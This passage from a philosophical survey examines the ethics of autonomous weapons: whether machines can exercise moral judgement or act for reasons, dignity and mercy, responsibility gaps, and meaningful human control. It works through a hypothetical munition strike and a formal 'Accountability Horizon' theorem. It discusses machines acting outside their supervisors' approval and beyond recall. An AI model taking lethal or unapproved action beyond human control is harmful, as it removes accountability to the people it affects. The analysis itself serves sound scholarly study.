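2. Moral judgement is not codifiable.
3. Therefore no machine can exercise moral judgement.

A further premise, that whoever decides to kill in war must exercise moral judgement, turns this into an objection to weapons.

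Most of the support is for the second premise. John McDowell argued in 1979 that however subtle a moral code is, applying it mechanically will seem wrong in some cases. Véliz's rule against making people cry fails in this way, because it needs an exception for vaccinating children. Jonathan Dancy goes further and denies that moral judgement uses general principles. Even philosophers who believe in principles often say that it takes judgement to see which one applies.

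The first premise is weaker. Purves and colleagues rely on Hubert Dreyfus, who argued that a computer following explicit instructions could never reproduce people's tacit knowledge. But *Should We Stop Killer Robots?* points out that in machine learning, the programmer supplies examples and a method for generalising from them, and need not write down any moral principles. This reply has become stronger since 2015, because a language model gets most of its behaviour from training on text. Such a model may still lack moral judgement, but the lack of a complete moral code is no longer enough to show this. The same difficulty applies to Steele and Heinze's argument, in *From Smart to Autonomous Weapons*, that morality is too ambiguous for the predetermined rules that would govern an "ethical" weapon.

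Even a sound argument about rules might not justify grounding the drone. Purves and colleagues distinguish three kinds of mistake. An empirical mistake is getting the facts wrong, such as taking a camera for a gun. A moral mistake is knowing the facts but weighing them wrongly, such as killing a family to gain ten minutes. A practical mistake is carrying out the right decision badly, such as firing a moment late. A machine without moral judgement might still make so few empirical and practical mistakes that it did better overall than a human.

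*Should We Stop Killer Robots?* compares a soldier with sound moral judgement, who picks the wrong target 20% of the time, with a machine that has no moral judgement but picks the wrong target only 5% of the time. Over 100 attacks, the soldier would hit 20 wrong targets and the machine 5. It is hard to argue that the soldier's judgement justifies the 15 extra victims. Purves and colleagues concede some of this, then turn to soldiers' reasons for killing.

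### The soldier who hates the enemy

The second argument allows that a machine might choose exactly as a good soldier would:

1. Whoever decides to kill someone in war should do so for the right reasons.
2. Acting for a reason requires mental attitudes that machines lack.
3. So a machine that selects people to kill does not kill them for the right reasons, even if they are lawful targets.
4. So there is a serious moral reason against deploying it.

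Purves and colleagues support the second premise with two rival theories of what it takes to act for a reason. On one, the agent must have a belief and a desire, and on the other, the agent must treat some consideration as a reason. They think a machine can meet neither condition, though Semler would disagree.

Purves and colleagues support the first premise with the case of a racist who longs to kill members of an ethnic group but fears the consequences. A neighbouring state, populated mainly by that group, then invades his country. He enlists, fights for a just cause and kills many enemy soldiers, always within the rules but out of hatred. Many people feel that something is wrong with these killings. Since the targets are lawful, they conclude that the fault lies in his reasons.

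Their other example, a sociopathic soldier, is closer to the drone. He hates nobody, but he does not see harm to someone as a reason against an act. An army with a choice would do better to send somebody else. Armies inevitably recruit a few such people by accident, but Purves and colleagues think that deploying autonomous weapons would be more like a policy of recruiting such people in large numbers.

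One reply is that a motive may reflect on the killer's character without affecting whether he may kill. Leveringhaus (2022), in *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, distinguishes two traditions. In one, the attacker's intentions determine whether a killing is permissible. In the other, it depends on whether the target has made himself liable to attack. Suppose the racist and a decent comrade see the sentry at the same time. If hatred makes a shot impermissible, only the comrade may fire, and their officer ought to ask about their feelings before giving the order. It seems more natural to say that both may fire and that one is a worse man. People may also dislike the example because they suspect that the racist would soon break the rules.

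Purves and colleagues answer that people do take a police officer's intentions into account when they judge her conduct on duty. Steele and Heinze similarly point out that intention separates a war crime from an accident. A commander who deliberately attacks civilians does something far worse than one who mistakes them for soldiers. But these commanders have different aims, whereas the racist and his comrade both aim to kill an enemy soldier and differ only in their motives.

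Another difficulty is that a machine that cannot act for the right reasons also cannot act for the wrong ones. Skerker and colleagues, two of whom wrote the 2015 paper, accept that this concern would favour machines if most soldiers killed from evil motives. Young (2022) goes further in *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill?*, arguing that a weapon incapable of acting for wrong reasons is morally preferable to real troops, even if those troops will probably act for the right ones. On his view, reasons alone would justify preferring soldiers only if the soldiers were ideal.

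Purves and colleagues accept that their objection applies to a landmine that can tell soldiers from children but not to an ordinary mine, because only the first selects its victims. They never claimed that the objection was absolute, and they still think the more discriminating mine might be an improvement overall.

### The rights that soldiers give up

Skerker and colleagues tried to find a better basis for the objection by asking why soldiers may kill one another at all. Their answer begins with a duty to support just institutions, including foreign ones. For example, a tourist is not wronged by having to obey a foreign police officer who acts properly on behalf of a just institution. Similarly, they model people who enlist as giving up their right not to be attacked by enemy soldiers who follow the rules. Enemy soldiers give up the same right, so both sides can fight without wronging each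 other. The model describes what a soldier's role involves, and does not assume that anyone signs such an agreement.

On this account, soldiers give up the right only to duty-bearers, people who can understand moral duties and restrain themselves because of them. A duty-bearer must appreciate the value of human life, and Skerker and colleagues think she learns this from her own life. She knows that she will die, has worked at projects and minded when they failed, and can see that other people's lives matter to them in the same way. The drone can't learn this way because it has no life of its own.

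The sentry therefore gave up his right not to be attacked by the rifleman, but kept that right against the drone. Nor can an officer transfer to the drone her own permission to attack him, just as a tax accountant's permission to read a client's papers does not entitle him to send them to another firm. Skerker and colleagues conclude that a soldier wounded in ordinary combat has no grounds to resent the enemy who shot him, but would have grounds to resent an officer who sent a robot to shoot him.

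This account has an advantage over the argument from right reasons. It requires that soldiers be able to act for moral reasons, whether or not they do so in a particular case. Its supporters can therefore condemn the drone without assuming that most soldiers kill from good motives.

But the model's justification for the exchange of rights partly undermines its conclusion. The exchange is justified by its benefits to both sides, including protection from needless violence. A drone that never shot a surrendering man would protect soldiers better than a frightened rifleman does, so it seems reasonable to model soldiers as allowing enemy officers to use one. Skerker and colleagues would answer that only a duty-bearer can hold a permission to kill. The officer is a duty-bearer, however, so they must also show that she is not the one attacking the sentry.

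They admit that their account of soldiers' equality is controversial, and offer it mainly to explain why people find killing by robots repugnant. One of the three says he does not fully share this aversion, and that being killed by a robot seems no worse to him than being killed by a terrorist.

### Dignity and mercy

The philosopher Peter Asaro argues that people write laws for other people to interpret. Skerker and colleagues report his view that the right to due process is essentially a right to question the rules and whether they fit the case, and to appeal to human understanding. Christof Heyns, a former United Nations special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, argued that a machine treats the people it kills merely as targets and not as unique human beings. Both hold that killing by machine violates the victim's dignity, even if a human attacker would have been entitled to kill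 him.

Asaro's point fits a police arrest better than a battle, since a rifleman doesn't give the sentry a hearing either. Heyns's point is harder to dismiss, but Leveringhaus observes that soldiers have no moral claim against their enemies not to be attacked. He adds that whoever programmed the machine to attack enemy soldiers decided that they should die. The machine makes only what he calls a micro-choice, such as attacking this sentry and not the man beside him, and in war such things are often a matter of chance.

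In *Robots and respect* (2016), Robert Sparrow argues that the argument from respect is strongest if the robot itself does the killing. If commanders are killing by means of the robot, what respect requires depends largely on convention. Conventions can matter morally. Spitting on a grave hurts nobody, but it is an insult because of what people take it to mean. Sparrow thinks this kind of conventional meaning is enough to demand a ban on these robots. Yet conventions change, and if armies used such robots for fifty years, people might come to regard them much as they now regard artillery.

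Leveringhaus's own argument rests on the human ability not to shoot. Soldiers have often held their fire even when they were ordered and entitled to attack. A rifleman might see a sentry reading a letter and decide to leave him alone. He doesn't owe the sentry mercy, but it is still good that he can show it. An autonomous drone that has selected the sentry as a target will attack as programmed.

Leveringhaus accepts that saving enough lives could justify the loss of mercy, because nobody has a right to mercy. He puts the burden of proof on those who want to replace soldiers with machines. Most deontologists, however, would refuse to accept a true violation of dignity to get better results.

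### Missiles and remote pilots

A missile has no reasons for killing anyone, though the person who launches it does, and few people think the missile's lack of reasons makes it wrong to use. Robillard (2017), in *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong*, thinks autonomous weapons are no different. If the weapon is not an agent, he argues, its decisions are really those of the people who built, programmed and deployed it. He compares the software to an office full of workers following procedures, and thinks it makes no moral difference which one carries out a collective decision.

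If the weapon is an agent, Robillard continues, it can bear responsibility itself and may also have rights. Switching it off or sending it to war could then be a serious wrong. Zárdai (2023), in *Why Autonomous Agents Should Not Be Built for War*, similarly argues that it would be cruel to create machines with human-like capacities only to kill and be killed. If he is right, engineers cannot escape the argument from right reasons by building a machine that has moral reasons of its own.

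Skerker and colleagues accept Robillard's point for simple machines but think a sophisticated weapon falls between a tool and a moral agent. It could obey the laws of war by making few empirical and practical mistakes, without being able to make moral judgments. They say that because the weapon selects its own targets, the officer who deploys it does not count as targeting the people it kills.

This last step is doubtful. The officer may not know that the sentry exists, but a gunner who shells a trench does not know who is in it either. An image classifier that picks out uniforms does little that could count as making a decision. Robillard's reply therefore works well for such a machine, and for the munition in the radar case. It is less convincing for a system that reads reports and attacks on grounds its commander never considered. Even where it works, it does not address Leveringhaus's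 concern, because an officer with excellent reasons for launching the drone cannot take pity on a sentry she never sees.

The arguments about rules, right reasons and ceded rights depend on the weapon being autonomous. They do not count against a piloted drone or an ordinary missile, because a person chooses the target and can judge whether to attack it. Skerker and colleagues give the example of a missile officer on a submarine, who never sees what his missile does but can still grapple with the fact that the people it will kill value their lives as he values his.

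The dignity argument also counts against older weapons if it condemns impersonal or arbitrary killing. Leveringhaus compares the drone to a mortar crew, whose shell may kill any soldier near where it lands, or none. He also doubts that NATO pilots bombing from 15,000 feet during the Kosovo war were thinking mainly about the value of human life. He argues that either these ways of killing also violate dignity or autonomous killing does not.

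His own argument counts against some weapons more than others. A drone pilot can watch the sentry and still decide not to fire. A bomber crew sees far less but still has to decide whether to press the button. Once a missile that can't be redirected is launched, nobody can show mercy, just as with the autonomous drone, but before the launch someone could have decided to spare that particular target.

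### Five deaths or ten

The roboticist Ronald Arkin argues that an autonomous weapon need only behave better than the average soldier. *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems* reports that he relies mainly on a United States Army survey from the Iraq War. Troops admitted to war crimes, described others that nobody had reported, and often did not know what counted as a war crime. A machine feels neither fear nor a desire for revenge, so Arkin thinks it might spare civilians whom a soldier would kill. The survey supports his view that soldiers often behave badly, but it cannot show that a machine would behave better.

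Renic and Schwarz (2023), in *Crimes of Dispassion*, argue against the idea that systematic killing without emotion is an improvement, noting that it played a part in some of the darkest episodes in history. Fear and rage cause some massacres, but others needed officials who calmly followed procedure. A machine would have no desire for revenge, but it would also feel no revulsion at killing. Heller (2023), however, in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, challenges critics who object to autonomous weapons because machines lack human understanding and compassion.

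Suppose Arkin is right. In an invented campaign, soldiers would lawfully kill 100 enemy soldiers and wrongly kill 10 civilians. Machines would achieve the same military result and kill the same number of enemy soldiers, but wrongly kill 5 civilians. What would someone who holds the objection have to claim to favour using the soldiers?

If being killed by a machine is an extra wrong, all 105 of the machines' victims suffer it. With each wrongful death counted as 1 and each extra wrong as *w*, the machines' total is 5 + 105*w* and the soldiers' total is 10. The machines' total is higher only if *w* is greater than 1/21, or about 0.05.

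Accepting this claim means letting five more civilians die so that humans, not machines, kill 100 enemy soldiers who would die in any case. That makes the claim less modest than it may sound. Oddly, the case against machines also becomes easier to make as more enemy soldiers are killed. With only 20 lawful killings in the campaign, *w* would have to exceed 1/5.

A deontologist may refuse to add up wrongs in this way. She then has to say that the five civilians should die however small the extra wrong is, and perhaps that 500 should. Few of the philosophers discussed here accept this. Purves and colleagues would let their objection be outweighed if machines were significantly better morally than soldiers, and Skerker and colleagues leave open whether theirs should outweigh the consequences.

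Another defence of the machines does not depend on adding up lives. Simpson and Müller (2016) argue in *Just War and Robots’ Killings* that the crucial question is whether the machines redistribute risk fairly. Suppose soldiers would have killed ten villagers caught in crossfire, while the machines would kill five farmers in a distant valley whose irrigation pumps look like rocket launchers. The farmers would have been safe if the army had sent soldiers, so the lower total does not answer their complaint. Nobody would have that complaint if the machines simply put the same villagers at less risk.

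This comparison depends on whether machines would halve the number of wrongful deaths. Leveringhaus doubted in 2022 that they would do any better than people, and warned that a fully armed weapon can do far more damage than a single soldier. Machines might also make it easier to start a campaign, because fewer of the army's own troops would be at risk. If commanders launched two such campaigns where they would otherwise have launched one, the machines would wrongly kill ten civilians in total, as many as human soldiers would have killed in the single campaign.

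## Philosophical argument: do autonomous weapons leave nobody responsible?

When a soldier wrongly kills a farmer, the farmer's family can demand that the soldier answer for it. If a machine kills him, the family may have to turn to the engineers who built it, the official who bought it and the officer who launched it, and each may have a good excuse. If the machine is not a moral agent, it leaves a responsibility gap only if all of these people have good excuses. Two papers from the 2000s argued that they would.

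### Two arguments for a gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, was concerned with learning machines of every kind, not just weapons. He argued as follows:

1. The makers and operators of a machine are responsible for what it does only if they can predict its behaviour.
2. Nobody can predict, even in principle, how a machine that learns will behave.
3. So its makers and operators are not responsible for what it does.
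4. Traditional ideas of responsibility offer nobody else to hold responsible, so there is a gap.

Society could avoid the gap by giving up learning machines, but Matthias considered this unrealistic.

Older machines rarely raised this problem. *The Responsibility Gap and LAWS* (Oimann, 2023), a survey of the debate about lethal autonomous weapon systems, says that most legal systems blame the maker if a machine fails to work within its specifications, and the user if it works within them but is used unlawfully. This rule is hard to apply to a machine that keeps learning after delivery. For example, a sentry gun that adapts to what it sees may fire at something it would have ignored when it was tested, even though its users have followed the manual.

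Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, asked whom to hold responsible when an autonomous weapon does something that would normally count as a war crime. In his example, an aircraft controlled by an advanced artificial intelligence deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have clearly shown that they want to surrender. A human pilot who did this would face trial. Sparrow's argument has four premises:

1. Fighting a just war requires that there be someone whom others can justly hold responsible for the deaths that occur in it.
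2. Nobody can justly hold the programmers responsible for deaths that an autonomous weapon causes.
3. Nobody can justly hold the commander who ordered its use responsible for them.
4. Nobody can justly hold the machine responsible for them.

If nobody else can be held responsible, it follows that using such weapons in war is unethical. The first premise reflects Sparrow's view that an army owes its enemies a minimum of respect, which is to value their lives enough that someone accepts responsibility for ending them.

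He accepts that careless programmers deserve blame. But if they told the army about the weapon's limits, the army took on the risk by using it anyway. And the more autonomous the weapon is, the more it makes choices that its programmers neither predicted nor controlled. He compares programmers to parents, whom people don't usually blame for what their children do after leaving home.

Armies already hold officers responsible when artillery shells go astray, since an officer who orders a bombardment knows that some will. Sparrow thinks this is fair for a weapon that somebody aims. If the weapon chooses its own targets, though, punishing the officer means punishing her for a decision she didn't make.

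Sparrow holds that a machine, like anything else, can be punished only if it can suffer. A court could order someone to dismantle an autonomous aircraft, but this would not punish the aircraft unless it suffered as a result. If engineers built a machine that could suffer, it might deserve as much protection as the soldiers it replaced, and there would be little moral point in sending it instead of them. Cogley, in *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, calls the whole argument the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection.

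Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers. A ten-year-old with a rifle decides for himself whom to shoot, so his commander does not fully control him, but he is too young to bear the blame. Sparrow expects that autonomous weapons will likewise, for some time, be too independent for their commanders to be held responsible for what they do, without being capable enough to be held responsible themselves.

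The comparison can also support the opposite conclusion. Most people would blame a commander who sends a ten-year-old into a village with a rifle, and they would blame him more because nobody can rely on a child to choose targets. Sparrow could reply that people blame the commander for arming a child, and that he deserves this blame even if the child shoots nobody. Several replies to Sparrow's argument face the same difficulty.

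### Excuses in the radar case

Neither argument excuses everyone in the radar case. The procurement official had mentioned the lack of tests on weather radars only in an annex, and the analyst had knowingly worked from an old list of protected sites. Matthias's second premise is also doubtful here, because the developer could have found out how the classifier would label this model of weather radar by testing it on one.

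Several small faults by these people together killed six technicians, and it is hard to say how much blame each person deserves. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. Oimann distinguishes it from a responsibility gap because there is still someone to blame, even if only the group as a whole. She also denies that each death comes with a fixed amount of responsibility to divide up. If two people push a third off a bridge, for example, each is fully responsible for the murder.

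A real responsibility gap requires a version of the case without those faults. Suppose the developer had tested the munition on every known model of weather radar and everyone had read the results. The analyst had updated the list that morning, and the technicians set up their radar an hour later without telling anyone. The munition still made one of its rare mistakes. Everyone then has a much better excuse, and Sparrow would say that nobody is responsible for the six deaths.

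### Whether commanders are in control

Johannes Himmelreich rejects Sparrow's claim about commanders. He argues that a commander controls whether an autonomous weapon does harm simply by being in command of it, even if she does not control how. Similarly, a dam keeper who opens the sluices cannot steer the water, but he controls whether the valley floods.

Oimann reports a related view from Sven Nyholm, who thinks it is a mistake to consider the robot's agency in isolation. He compares a military robot to a child who gardens at a parent's suggestion while the parent watches. The child may do most of the digging, but the parent started the project and can stop it. The comparison suits a weapon with a human on the loop better than the munition in the radar case, which nobody could watch or recall.

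A commander can control whether something happens without being to blame for it. If she had not sent a truck for fuel, its driver would not have hit a cyclist who swerved into the road, but nobody blames her for the death. Oimann points out that a commander can fairly be held responsible only if she knew, or ought to have known, that her decision would lead to a certain kind of harm. With complex software, it is hard to say how much she ought to know. Commanders also influence how their soldiers behave by training them, whereas other people largely determine how an autonomous weapon behaves.

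Himmelreich therefore has a good answer to the claim that commanders lack control, but it does not address Matthias's argument, which is about prediction. In the careful version of the radar case, the commander decided whether a munition would search for radars in the valley, but had no reason to think technicians were there.

### Sharing the responsibility

Marcus Schulzke would divide responsibility among developers, commanders and civilian officials according to how much each contributed to what the weapon did wrong. He thinks commanders would be responsible to roughly the same extent as they are for human soldiers, because they can limit what both soldiers and weapons are allowed to do. Seumas Miller treats collective responsibility as joint responsibility, which each contributor to the result bears together with the others. On both views, the lack of one clear culprit does not by itself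 mean that nobody is responsible.

This is a good description of the original radar case, where the official and the analyst both made mistakes. It is less helpful in the careful version, because if six people have each done nothing wrong, they have no blame to share.

Niël Conradie goes further, arguing that a military organisation can itself be responsible for something when none of its members is. His argument relies on a voting puzzle that Philip Pettit has used to show that a group can reach a decision all its members oppose. For example, three officers might have to decide whether to clear a munition for use. They agree to vote separately on three questions and to clear it if a majority answers yes to each.

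| Officer | Is it reliable? | Is it needed? | Can crews use it safely? | Would clear it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | |

Each officer thinks the munition fails on one point and would reject it. But each question passes by two votes to one, so the board clears it. Conradie would say the board is responsible for this decision if its procedure as a whole can recognise moral reasons and respond to them. Fischer and Ravizza set much the same standard for individuals. A machine could be part of such a procedure without being a moral agent, since the standard applies to the whole procedure.

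The officers may not be as innocent as they appear in the puzzle, since they could have noticed the result and refused to sign. Conradie accepts that individuals can share the blame. He holds that a member who opposed a group's decision can still share the group's blame for it unless she leaves.

Another objection is that punishing an organisation hurts people who had no say in what it did. Conradie replies that sending a murderer to prison also hurts his children, but few people conclude from this that nobody should go to prison. Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard object that the engineers, firms and officers behind a weapon do not act as one body with shared intentions. Conradie largely agrees that such a loose network does not, but he applies his argument to the military organisation that uses the weapon.

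A collective agent would fill some gaps in responsibility, especially where an organisation had all the relevant facts but no single member did. But in the careful version of the radar case, neither the air force as a whole nor anyone in it could have learned of the technicians in time.

### Holding the machine to account

Daniel Tigard denies that there is a responsibility gap, because he thinks existing practices of holding others responsible are flexible enough to cope with machines. Besides punishing wrongdoers, people demand explanations from them and try to change how they behave. As Oimann reports, Tigard suggests restricting where a machine may operate, withdrawing its permissions, or rewriting its code. A machine that learns might then behave better, even though it can't suffer.

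These measures make sense, but airlines do the same with a faulty aircraft. When they ground it and replace its rudder, nobody thinks they have held the aircraft accountable for the crash. A machine would be accountable only if people could properly demand an answer from it. Oimann rejects treating present weapons as genuine moral agents, since their software and hardware still limit what they can decide.

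Tigard is more convincing about the people involved. Sparrow moves quickly from the claim that nobody deserves punishment to the claim that nobody is responsible. But even if the commander in the careful version is guilty of nothing, she can still owe the families an explanation of why she ordered the mission, an apology, and help in preventing another such strike.

### Blame for the launch

Unpredictability, which Matthias treats as an excuse, can also be grounds for blame. Conradie imagines a commander who has dogs trained to kill enemy soldiers and releases them into an area where he cannot oversee them. The dogs unexpectedly attack civilians. The commander did not intend this or know it would happen, but he chose to release animals he could not control. Similarly, a drunk driver cannot excuse herself by saying she was too drunk to steer.

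On this view, deploying an unpredictable weapon is already a wrong that someone must answer for. Sebastian Köhler, Neil Roughley and Hanno Sauer likewise argue that people who risked harm can always be held to account. Oimann objects that such replies often address a different question from the one raised by those who believe in a gap, which is who is responsible for the deaths once they have happened. A manufacturer's duty to build a safe rifle does not settle whether a soldier is to blame for a particular shot. But she notes that the two kinds of responsibility are harder to separate for autonomous weapons, because developers now partly decide what counts as a target.

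Suppose two commanders launch the same badly tested munition over similar valleys. One hits an enemy radar and the other kills six technicians. If the only wrong is the launch, the two commanders are equally guilty, and it is unclear whether either has answered for the deaths. The same problem arises outside war. People usually blame a drunk driver who kills a child more than an equally drunk driver who gets home safely. Philosophers call this moral luck and have argued about it for decades.

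The more serious limit is that not every launch is reckless. Köhler also compares AI systems to police dogs and racehorses. An owner who fails to take precautions is responsible for the harm that follows, but if everyone has taken proper care, Köhler thinks nobody may be responsible, and he calls such a case an accident rather than a responsibility gap.

### Accepting responsibility in advance

Champagne and Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose that if nobody would otherwise be responsible for what the machines do, someone could volunteer to be. This person would accept responsibility in advance in return for the prestige of a high office. She would need no other causal connection with the machines' actions.

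Agreeing to take the blame does not make someone blameworthy. A mother may offer to go to prison in place of her son, but the crime is still his. The proposal makes more sense for other forms of accountability. Ministers sometimes resign over mistakes they did not make, and an officeholder could have a duty to explain, compensate and resign in the same way.

Taddeo and Blanchard propose a "moral gambit", which requires more than an official who takes responsibility in name only. The people who design, develop or deploy an autonomous weapon know that it may do something unforeseen, and freely accept moral responsibility for that too. They must hope that nothing goes wrong, but if something does, they must take the blame as a judgement on their own character. Taddeo and Blanchard add that institutions must give them full information about the weapon, and that nobody may order them to accept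 this responsibility.

They do not allow the gambit for lethal weapons, because it would risk other people's lives. But they classify a weapon by its purpose rather than its effects, so a system meant only to destroy equipment counts as non-lethal. A commander who sent a munition to destroy an unmanned radar might therefore be allowed to take the gambit, even though the munition could kill six technicians.

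Military incentives weaken both proposals. Armies tend to promote officers who accept difficult missions, so an officer may expect to lose her next post if she refuses to sign, which makes her consent less free. Senior officers can pass the duty to sign down to a subordinate who cannot refuse. They may also influence whether anyone investigates a strike or publishes what happened. If the organisation that benefits from the weapon also decides when to enforce the promise, an officer can enjoy the prestige with little risk of punishment. An outside body with access to the records could reduce this problem.

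### What is missing when nobody is to blame

The debate so far has mostly been about blame. Santoni de Sio (2021) and his co-author Mecacci distinguish four gaps, each of which could appear in the radar case:

- A culpability gap exists when nobody deserves blame for a harm. The careful version is an example.
- A moral accountability gap exists when people cannot understand or explain to one another what they did by means of a machine. For example, the commander may be unable to tell the families why the munition took a weather radar for an air-defence radar.
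- A public accountability gap exists when officials cannot explain their decisions to the public. A ministry might have no answer for parliament because the manufacturer keeps its test results secret.
- An active responsibility gap exists when people do not know about their duties to prevent harm, or lack the ability or motivation to carry them out. In the original case, perhaps nobody thought it was their job to make sure that the commander read the annex.

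Matthias's argument is mainly about culpability. The other gaps can exist even when someone is clearly to blame, and machine learning is not their only cause, since secrecy can produce a public accountability gap around a weapon with fixed rules. The best remedy for one gap may do nothing for another. Oimann makes this point about technical records. A perfect log of the munition's flight would show what caused the strike, but not whether anyone deserves blame for it. The authors place most of their hope in meaningful human control, which is control good enough to make the person in charge properly responsible.

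In 2016, John Danaher identified another problem, which he calls the retribution gap. He cites evidence that people want to find someone to punish when something morally terrible happens. If a robot does the harm, that desire may remain when there is no suitable person to punish. Oimann thinks this is why compensation cannot fully close a responsibility gap, since it may pay for a funeral and still leave the family resentful.

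However, a desire to punish does not show that anyone deserves punishment, and it can be dangerous. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo, 2026), a report on people who work with drone swarms, mainly in disaster relief, warns that blame tends to fall on the operator nearest the system, who serves as a "moral crumple zone". In the radar case, that operator might be the person who typed in the limits and pressed the button.

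Danaher argued in 2022 that some responsibility gaps are welcome. Some choices are tragic because every option involves a serious wrong and no answer is clearly right. A commander who has one platoon and two villages to defend may blame herself for years whichever she chooses. If a machine made the choice, she might avoid this, provided nobody then insisted on blaming a human.

This argument applies to a narrow range of cases. It does not cover diving on a weather radar, which was a mistake rather than a tragic choice. Knowing that they will have to live with a decision may also be part of what makes commanders careful.

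### A theorem about accountability

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, claim to have proved that a gap is sometimes unavoidable. They model a group of humans and AI agents who influence one another, and ask whether anyone could divide responsibility for every type of outcome among the members in a way that satisfies four axioms:

- **Attributability:** a member bears responsibility only if its actions affected the probability of the outcome.
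- **Foreseeability Bound:** a member's share of responsibility is no greater than the probability of the outcome, given what the member did and knew.
- **Non-Vacuity:** at least one member's share reaches a set minimum above zero.
- **Completeness:** the shares add up to 1.

The problem arises when humans and machines form a loop in which each influences the next. Tibebu and Shemtaga score each machine's autonomy by multiplying how often it acts outside what its supervisor would approve by how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. They argue that if *a* is the lowest autonomy score among the machines in the loop, then for some outcomes no member of the loop can have foresight greater than 1 − *a*.

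The Foreseeability Bound then limits each member's share to at most 1 − *a*. Attributability rules out a share for anyone outside the loop, because only its members affect these outcomes. If the loop has *n* members, the shares add up to at most *n*(1 − *a*). Completeness requires them to add up to 1, which is impossible if *a* is greater than 1 − 1/*n*. Tibebu and Shemtaga call this threshold the Accountability Horizon.

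For example, an operator might keep redirecting a swarm of drones that adapts to her corrections. If the swarm counts as one agent, the loop has two members and the threshold is 0.5. If the swarm acts outside her approval 80% of the time and its beliefs are 75% independent of hers, then *a* is 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. She and the swarm can each bear at most 0.4 of the responsibility, which leaves 0.2 that nobody can bear.

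The theorem does not apply without such a loop, and according to the paper, responsibility can then always be divided. The radar case has no loop, because orders and data flowed towards the munition and nothing came back before the strike. Oddly, this means that responsibility can be divided for a munition that nobody could recall, but might not be for a supervised swarm.

A military chain of command does not satisfy the axioms in general, even when every member is human. A commander can be responsible for failing to punish a crime that was already over when she heard of it. If that counts as responsibility for the crime, it violates Attributability, since she had no effect on it. Armies also blame officers for what they should have known, but the Foreseeability Bound depends only on what they did know, so an officer could reduce her share of responsibility by not reading reports. Completeness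 fails because armies do not divide a fixed total of responsibility. A soldier who shoots a prisoner and the officer who ordered it can both be fully responsible. Non-Vacuity comes closest to holding, since a chain of command exists partly to ensure that someone is in charge, but it also fails if a death is nobody's fault.

The theorem also shows less about autonomy than it seems to. Suppose that one mortar shell in a thousand falls short and kills a civilian, and that a crew of three knows this. Each member could foresee the death with a probability of only 0.001, so the Foreseeability Bound limits their combined share of responsibility to 0.003. This conflicts with Completeness, even though the case involves no AI and no loop. The paper avoids this result by assuming that the members' foresight always adds up to at least 1, which is false for rare accidents.

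The limit on foresight is also doubtful. If someone releases a swarm over a crowded market with orders to attack people, anyone can predict that people will die, even though nobody can predict the swarm's path. The paper also lets machines bear shares of responsibility, so even below the threshold it might assign half the blame to something that is not a moral agent.

Tibebu and Shemtaga tested their formulas on 3,000 randomly generated groups, which they say checks the model's consistency but not whether it fits real systems. They also note that the impossibility disappears if responsibility requires only that the group as a whole affected the outcome, which is close to Conradie's position. The theorem is therefore a reason to be careful about dividing blame into individual shares, but it does not show that anyone in an army escapes responsibility.

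### Accidents of war

In the careful version of the radar case, six people die although nobody was malicious, reckless or negligent. Simpson and Müller compare such deaths to the collapse of a well-built bridge. Society decides how reliable a bridge has to be, engineers and builders have to meet that standard, and drivers have to respect the weight limit. If the bridge falls because one of them failed, that person is responsible. But perhaps nobody is responsible if it falls in a storm so rare that the standard reasonably did not cover it.

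Many such deaths also occur in wars without robots. At dusk, a careful rifleman may shoot a man whose umbrella looks exactly like a rifle. Patrick Taylor Smith argues that critics wrongly treat unaccountable deaths as unique to autonomous weapons, and Dan Saxon observes that people tolerate similar gaps in accountability for other complex weapons. If Sparrow's first premise requires someone to blame for every death, it rules out any war in which soldiers make honest mistakes. A weaker premise would require only that someone answer for the decision to use force and the risks it involved, which the commander in the careful version can do.

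Autonomous weapons may still differ from riflemen in how often such accidents happen and how closely they resemble one another. Suppose 2% of the munition's attacks hit the wrong kind of radar. Nobody could have predicted the deaths of these six technicians, but an air force that plans 50 attacks should expect about one mistaken strike. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. Somebody decided that a 2% error rate was acceptable. The families can ask that person why, and there may be a good reason.

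However, the errors may not be independent. If every munition carries the same classifier and one misidentifies a type of weather radar, the others probably will too, whereas one rifleman's mistake about an umbrella does not make the next rifleman more likely to repeat it. In a country with many such radars, the true error rate could be far higher than 2%.

This also means that the excuse should work only once. After the first strike on a weather radar, an officer who launches the same munition in the same conditions can no longer say that nobody could have known. In the original case, however, the staff believed for two days that they had destroyed an air-defence radar, and in that time they could have launched another munition believing they had done nothing wrong. An army that never examined its strikes could use the excuse indefinitely, so its commanders should answer for failing to examine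 them.

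## Conceptual work on control: when is the human in charge properly responsible?

A person in charge of a weapon is properly responsible for what it does only if they have good enough control over it. The operator in the radar case entered the limits and pressed the button, so in one sense she was in charge of the munition. But she could not call it back, and she had no say in how old the list of protected sites was or whether anyone had tested the munition on weather radars. Blaming her for the six deaths would mean treating her as if she had controlled far more than she did.

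### What the person in charge needs

A lieutenant in charge of an armed drone that picks its own targets along a stretch of front needs to know roughly what it will do there. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) cite a list by Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, of what a general should consider before using such a weapon. The list includes whether the weapon can comply with the law in that particular place, whether staff could switch it off at once, whether the enemy could tamper with its software, and how well its operators are trained. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubt that commanders can assess all this merely because official procedures require it.

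Scholars disagree about how much the lieutenant must be able to predict. Heyns (2017) held that autonomous systems are outside human control to the extent that they respond unpredictably. Miller (2025), in *Collective Moral Responsibility, Institutionalisation and Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems (LAWS)*, treats control as a matter of degree, which unpredictability reduces but need not eliminate. Miller's view is more convincing. The lieutenant may not know which trench the drone will attack, but if it carries a small charge, flies only three kilometres and operates where no civilians remain, she knows the worst it is likely to do.

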